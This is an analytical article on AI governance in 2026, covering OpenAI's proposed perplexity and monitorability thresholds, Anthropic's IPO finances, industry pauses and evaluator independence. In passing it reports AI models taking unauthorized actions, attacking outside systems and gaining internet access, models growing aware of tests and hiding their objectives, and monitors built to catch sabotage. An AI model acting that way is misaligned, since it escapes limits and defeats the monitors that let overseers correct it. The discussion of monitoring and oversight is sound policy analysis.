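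Perplexity would therefore make a reasonable early warning but a poor limit on its own. It also cannot by itself show how far a model exceeds people, because OpenAI has no human score on the same scale. Pachocki, however, proposed using it alongside other measurements. Publishing OpenAI's scores was a useful contribution, which Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed.

### Whether people can still monitor the model

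The second half of OpenAI's proposal, which may matter more, was that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because the company's models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. At present, monitors mostly read a model's written reasoning, the chain of thought that the Frontier Model Forum wanted companies to keep readable. Pachocki gave a successor to these monitors as an example of a suitable milestone.

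In one possible test, Northgate would hide 100 attempted acts of sabotage among a million ordinary tasks, and a monitor would have to catch at least 95 without flagging so much harmless activity that staff start ignoring its alerts. These numbers are invented because Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters reporting cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

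Such a test would track the actual danger more closely than perplexity does, because a company that can reliably see what a model is doing has a fair chance of stopping it in time. But the test would have to be realistic enough that the model did not recognise it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests, and current methods of checking alignment to work less well, around the 0.68 to 0.70 range. The condition for passing the limit may therefore become harder to verify just as companies reach the limit. That would be acceptable if companies had to wait until they could verify it, but if each company judged its own results, commercial pressure would favour a lenient reading.

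The two proposals of 30 November could complement each other. Amodei's waiting period is easy to check but applies almost equally to harmless and dangerous models. OpenAI's thresholds depend on capability and oversight, but nobody yet knows how to set them. Amodei's fifth principle already gives the government power to enforce thresholds, while OpenAI's proposal does not.

### Governments after the accord

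The Trump administration preferred companies' promises and existing law to new rules. Shortly before the accord, Trump wrote that he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would "rein things in if we have to". He has since announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI matters with the government and engage with the public, and has considered a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety.

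His administration does have a process for reviewing frontier models, dating from an executive order of 2 June, but it is also voluntary and mostly secret. On 9 September advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework behind it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner". An unpublished test could help the government, but it could not give one company much confidence about how another was behaving.

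State law is likely to be a point of conflict. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, lists among Trump's achievements a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from differing state rules. But Amodei's plan would let states go further than Congress.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Punto Informatico notes that this may improve the prospects for a federal law, but Trump can veto one, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Some members of Congress also think Amodei's plan does too little. Rep. Greg Casar, who had pressed Anthropic over its incidents in September, answered the November essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," and promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently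 outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A ban like that would be simpler in principle than a speed limit, but it would need an agreed definition of superintelligence, a problem OpenAI hoped perplexity would help to solve. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. These answers suggest that the public favours some kind of action, but they don't show which policy people would support.

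The European Union already imposes binding duties on developers of the most advanced models, so some of the accord's signatories face legal consequences there for conduct that would only break a voluntary commitment in the United States. Amodei applauded the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline would not commit China to a waiting period, which is partly why his plan depends on export controls.

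By early December, the main promises and proposals stood as follows:

| Measure | Who promised or proposed it | What had happened | Who outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models in training and use | The accord's six companies | OpenAI required one safety review before staff use and another before release | An auditor that each company chooses |
| Independent evaluation | The accord's six companies; Amodei and Altman had already promised to admit evaluators | Six METR researchers had worked inside Anthropic since mid-October | METR, at Anthropic |
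| Regular meetings on standards | The accord's six companies | OpenAI still did not know whether other labs had comparable standards | Nobody |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Amodei, for 60 to 90 days by law | Anthropic announced a 14-day trial | Evaluators inside Anthropic |
| A later start to the next large training run | Anthropic, by at least six weeks | Anthropic moved it from November to January | Evaluators inside Anthropic |
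| Shared capability limits | OpenAI | OpenAI published its perplexity scores, but no limit or date | Nobody, because the scores come from private code |
| Mandatory testing and power to block a model | Amodei, in June and November | Congress had not passed a law | Nobody yet |
| Penalties for deceptive safety promises | The FTC, under existing law | It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October | The FTC |

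## What companies gave up in 2026 and what they stood to gain

Anthropic's delay in starting its next model counts as restraint only if starting earlier would have benefited the company, and the same is true of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic is easier to examine because it had to publish its accounts before its initial public offering in November.

### Fixed bills and a fast market

Anthropic's sales in the three months to September were $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to a filing of 2 November reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice. Such capacity costs far more than capacity under a multi-year contract.

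The larger bills are still to come. By 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At last quarter's rate, a year's sales would bring in $67.8 billion, so sales have to keep growing to cover that year's computing bill. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

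Pausing would not reduce these bills much. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts and must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its income is far less certain, because about 79% comes from customers who pay for what they use and can switch when a rival has a better model. Anthropic told investors that slower growth than it expects could strain its cash and make defaults more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

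Anthropic could still survive a pause of several months. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale on 19 November raised a record $81 billion. A long pause would threaten the rapid growth that investors have paid for. After one day of trading, they valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. Each of the seven founders planned to sell $250 million of shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

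Customers also get a new model to compare every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, the last on 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

Some of Anthropic's competitors are also its suppliers. It has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, and it has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Both companies therefore earn money when Anthropic grows. Simple models of a race between two companies leave out these supply deals, which give Google and SpaceXAI a reason to want Anthropic to keep buying and some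 power over how fast it can go.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

A company that makes false statements in a prospectus can be sued, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. A warning in Anthropic's filing therefore shows that the company considered an outcome possible, but not how likely it thought that outcome was. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

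In its S-1, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), a risk that few companies list. Anthropic also wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It added that its ability to measure how aligned the models are "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

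thezvi read the same document and thought it played the danger down a great deal. Both readings are fair. The language is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which helps explain why investors might not care about the risk. Insurers usually charge riskier businesses higher premiums, but they cannot do that for a loss they are unable to cover. Share prices do not reflect the worst outcome either. If AI killed everyone, thezvi observed, Anthropic's shares and bonds would "perform identically". An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore extinction, so the stock market puts little pressure on a company to prevent it.

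Anthropic told investors in a filing that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to protect the model from theft. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

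thezvi found that Anthropic promised investors little about slowing down. It would admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but other limits on pace would have to apply across the industry. thezvi summarizes the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does more and more of the work of building AI. Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Investors therefore funded the same process that Amodei wants Congress to slow.

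Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply order the company to speed up. According to the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members should have no financial stake, can elect most of the board, but thezvi's reading is that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

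A pause therefore depends mainly on a few founders, whose fortunes are in Anthropic's shares. They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of those shares, which weakens their personal motive to keep the company growing. But Anthropic's charitable subsidiary also holds shares, so it has more to spend on charity if the company grows.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Company and period | What stopped | What prompted it | Evidence |
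|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of its Mythos models, which selected partners could use | The models' skill at cyberattacks | The release date is public, but the February date comes from Amodei |
| Anthropic, several weeks from late July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Its models' attacks on outside systems | Anthropic's own account, a month later |
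| OpenAI, two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and the abilities of its Astra model | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic, November to January | The start of initial training for its next model | Security and alignment work, with no incident | Its prospectus and Amodei's essay |

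The table leaves out a delay that outlasted OpenAI's two-week pause in August. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI may have given up more through this delay than through the pause itself.

OpenAI also has to keep spending computing power on its new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff have to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Adding 20% to every monitored run could easily be a larger burden than a two-week pause, which is about 4% of a year.

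Three of the five pauses followed an incident. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed theirs, a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher asked the companies to "do it proactively" next time, according to Fortune (2026). The table has two examples of a company acting before anything went wrong, both from Anthropic.

Holding Mythos back was probably the largest sacrifice. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected partners used the time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. An Anthropic product manager had told Axios in June that the company was being deliberately more conservative with the release.

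Anthropic withheld Mythos from customers but let its own staff use it. By April it was measuring how much Mythos Preview could speed up the code that trains AI models. The delay therefore cost Anthropic sales and reduced the risk of misuse, but it did little about a loss of control that begins inside the company. Anthropic's November hold on new frontier releases also does little about that risk, although its 14-day wait does restrict what a new model may do inside the company.

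The summer pauses also show how little the companies knew about each other's slowdowns. On 14 August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two and a half weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) revealed that Anthropic had paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. Both statements can be true, since the first concerned whole models and the second only some training environments. But a rival reading the August statement would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down alone, so Anthropic's pause could not reassure competitors while it was happening.

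*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, makes a similar complaint about the latest delay, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The six METR researchers who have worked inside the company since mid-October may be able to check. The newsletter's other complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October as a commercial risk, then announced the same delay in November as an act of leadership. Its reasons had also changed, from theft alone to theft and alignment.

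Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The people moved were about 2% of its roughly 5,300 staff, but a larger share of those who build models.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is weak evidence of restraint. Both companies were preparing share sales in August. A company can put off a sale because of the market, its accounts or a lawsuit, and a delay does not slow any training. OpenAI avoided having to satisfy public shareholders during a year of safety pauses, but gave up a chance to raise money for computing.

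Comparable pauses at Google, Meta and xAI are harder to identify. The leaders of all three signed the White House accord, but it did not require the companies to announce delays, and a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone. Google's run of releases suggests that any pause there did not delay its products for long. In September one of its executives said it was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei most wants to slow.

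Governments can also stop a model. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the federal government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend its two most powerful models. The order was not a sacrifice by Anthropic, and it withdrew finished models without delaying the next ones. itbb asked who would have the authority to stop the next model once Anthropic was a public company, and whether anyone would notice if they used that authority.

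### What six weeks are worth

Amodei called the latest delay substantial because leads in AI are short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his estimate that American companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

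The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough measure of the delay. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 6/52). On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, 5 points is a little over four months of progress, so a six-week delay would erase about a third of that lead.

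The lead lasted eight days, until Epoch reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. One release by a competitor had taken three times as many points off the lead as the delay would, so the delay looks small next to ordinary changes in the lead.

This calculation leaves out several things:

- **Timing.** The delay affects a model that customers will not see for months. Its staff could use the wait to prepare better data or training methods, and lose less than six weeks. They could also lose more, if a competitor's release arrives in the gap.
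- **Acceleration.** METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the index also rose twice as fast, six weeks would be worth 3.2 points.
- **Usefulness.** Two models with the same score can differ in practice. When Epoch tried both on tasks from its own work, Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra.
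- **Safety.** The index cannot show what Anthropic gains from six more weeks of work on security and alignment, which is the reason for the delay.

Measuring the delay in lost sales gives a different estimate. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. If they kept growing at that rate, and the delay pushed all future sales back by six weeks, sales in any given quarter would be about 16% lower. In a quarter the size of the last one, that is nearly $3 billion. The true figure is probably lower because customers will keep buying existing models, which Anthropic can keep improving.

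The delay may even have saved some money. A company that paid $5 billion in a quarter for capacity at short notice is short of chips, and it can use chips that are not training a new model to serve customers. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason, but the possible saving makes the delay a less costly signal than six weeks without any work would be.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, adding roughly $190 billion to its market value. Tech Trenches noted that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them, so the rise shows little about what investors thought of the delay. It does show that a company can announce a delay without its share price collapsing, which other companies might find useful to know.

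### Raising standards from the front

Amodei defends building frontier models at all with his "race to the top" argument. In the second pacing essay, he writes that Anthropic influences other companies by publishing safety techniques they can adopt and by attracting good researchers through responsible behavior. When someone chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

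Some events fit this account. Anthropic published the first safety framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same within a day. But rivals can copy Anthropic without being behind it, and they can also copy weakened commitments. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI adopted a clause allowing it to lower its own safeguards in response to careless rivals.

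Amodei admits the main difficulty, which is that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added that the approach still works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for staying in front. That is also hard to reconcile with a remark about the White House accord that the critic Nathan Calvin attributes to Anthropic: "you can't do safety from second place".

The value of the trade depends on how safe the "top" is. thezvi argues that Anthropic's example encourages others to build superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, which is a bad bargain if those practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to help them get the job. If so, rival companies may mainly learn what candidates think Anthropic wants to hear.

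Critics also say that Anthropic has changed its position on advancing AI capabilities. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. It might have learned that influence requires being at the frontier, as Amodei says, but a company that changes its position for that reason can do so again.

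Amodei's best evidence is the list of decisions that cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to win customers. It does not sell to companies controlled by China. In February it refused to give the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, and the government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using them. These decisions are hard to explain as publicity, but they mostly concern misuse. Very few of them slowed the development of more capable models, and a company would have to slow that development to show that it can resist the race.

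### Rules that large firms can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a post in which he described assessments and audits as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

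The arithmetic supports part of this. If complying with a law cost a developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of revenue for Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of sales, and 10% for a developer with sales of $500 million. If the law used the thresholds that Anthropic proposed in June, most start-ups and small custom models would be exempt. The burden would fall on medium-sized companies that had just crossed the thresholds, which are the most likely to become serious rivals.

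Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made almost the opposite complaint. He objected that rules aimed only at frontier labs would let the biggest companies write them and "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. Rules that exempt small firms would not burden them with paperwork, but his point about who writes the rules still stands, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill supports it.

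Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's position. The waiting period would most hurt the company whose models speed up research the most, which may well be Anthropic, and would give slower rivals time to catch up. Embedded evaluators would see how Anthropic trains its models, and Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the rules.

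Sacks made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who had spent years judging companies' claims, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that suit them. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by basing thresholds on what a model can do and letting someone other than the companies draft the tests.

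A related charge is that the companies want a cartel. Firms in a costly race can all gain by agreeing to slow down, since each can sell its current models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Computing costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, so the savings could be large. The market is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models.

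Anthropic's finances weaken this motive in the short run. It has already committed to paying for computing and needs much higher sales to afford it. Customers who pay by use tend to buy more when models improve, so slower improvement would hurt revenue. The motive would be stronger for companies that had not signed such contracts, or that were losing the race and wanted time to catch up.

### Warning of a danger while racing towards it

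On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Next Web and the center's newsletter.

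The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and they probably agreed about Anthropic for different reasons. A safety researcher may think the company ignores warnings that are correct, while an accelerationist may think it uses false warnings to get its way. As with the extinction statement of 2023, such broad support makes it hard to tell what the signatories want companies to do next.

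Amodei can consistently reply that a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going if it expects the others to race, as the payoff models show. In that case, its speed is not evidence that its warning is false. Karpf argues that Anthropic's lead is still a reason for suspicion. A company that is ahead and preparing to sell shares gains more than its rivals from freezing the race. Anthropic had reportedly told investors that it saw a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

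The charge is stronger against what Anthropic does by itself. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, up from more than 80% in May. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Yet the company told investors that it has to move in that direction to compete. The two positions differ in whether humans still do part of the work, and that part shrinks with each model. The 14-day wait is the only rule so far that protects it, and Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

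Amodei promised to stop if nobody could build AI safely, but, as thezvi noted, he did not explain how the company would find this out. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objects that Anthropic has never clearly set out what would make it halt. This is the most useful part of the criticism, because a company can fix the problem without waiting for its rivals. It could publish which test results would make it stop, and let its embedded evaluators see its actual results.

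Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen summarise. In Albergotti's article, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's employees were worried but argued that a worried company that keeps building "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, Anthropic's warnings do some harm as well as good, because other developers can point to its caution as proof that careful people think the work is acceptable.

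### Who pays the evaluators

Of the measures the companies promised, only outside evaluation could show whether they are keeping the rest, so it matters whom the evaluators depend on. The three investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack took no money from OpenAI. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it.

Embedded evaluators would cost a frontier company a trivial amount. Suppose each costs $1 million a year. Six of them, the number METR has inside Anthropic, would cost $6 million, which Anthropic earned in less than an hour at its third-quarter rate. For a nonprofit with a hypothetical budget of $30 million, the same payment would be a fifth of its income. The nonprofit would have a strong reason not to annoy the company, which would lose almost nothing by switching to a more agreeable evaluator.

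Financial auditing has long had this problem, because companies pay the firms that check their books. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and funded it with fees from listed companies. AI companies could pay similar fees, in proportion to the computing power they use, to a body that assigns evaluators. A company could then neither choose a lenient evaluator nor stop paying a strict one. The companies' existing joint fund for safety research would be a poor model, since the companies that pay for it also founded it.

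Amodei took American bank supervisors as his model. Banks pay fees towards these supervisors but cannot dismiss them, whereas evaluators work inside an AI company with its permission. Access can therefore matter more than money. thezvi reports that embedded evaluators have not received all the employee-like access that the companies promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

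METR has still been willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. It questioned the method behind one of the company's risk reports, while agreeing that the risk was low, and it published the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. That estimate was awkward for Anthropic because the company was calling for a slowdown, but it was also good news for its share sale, so it does not show whether Anthropic would accept a finding that hurt its sales.
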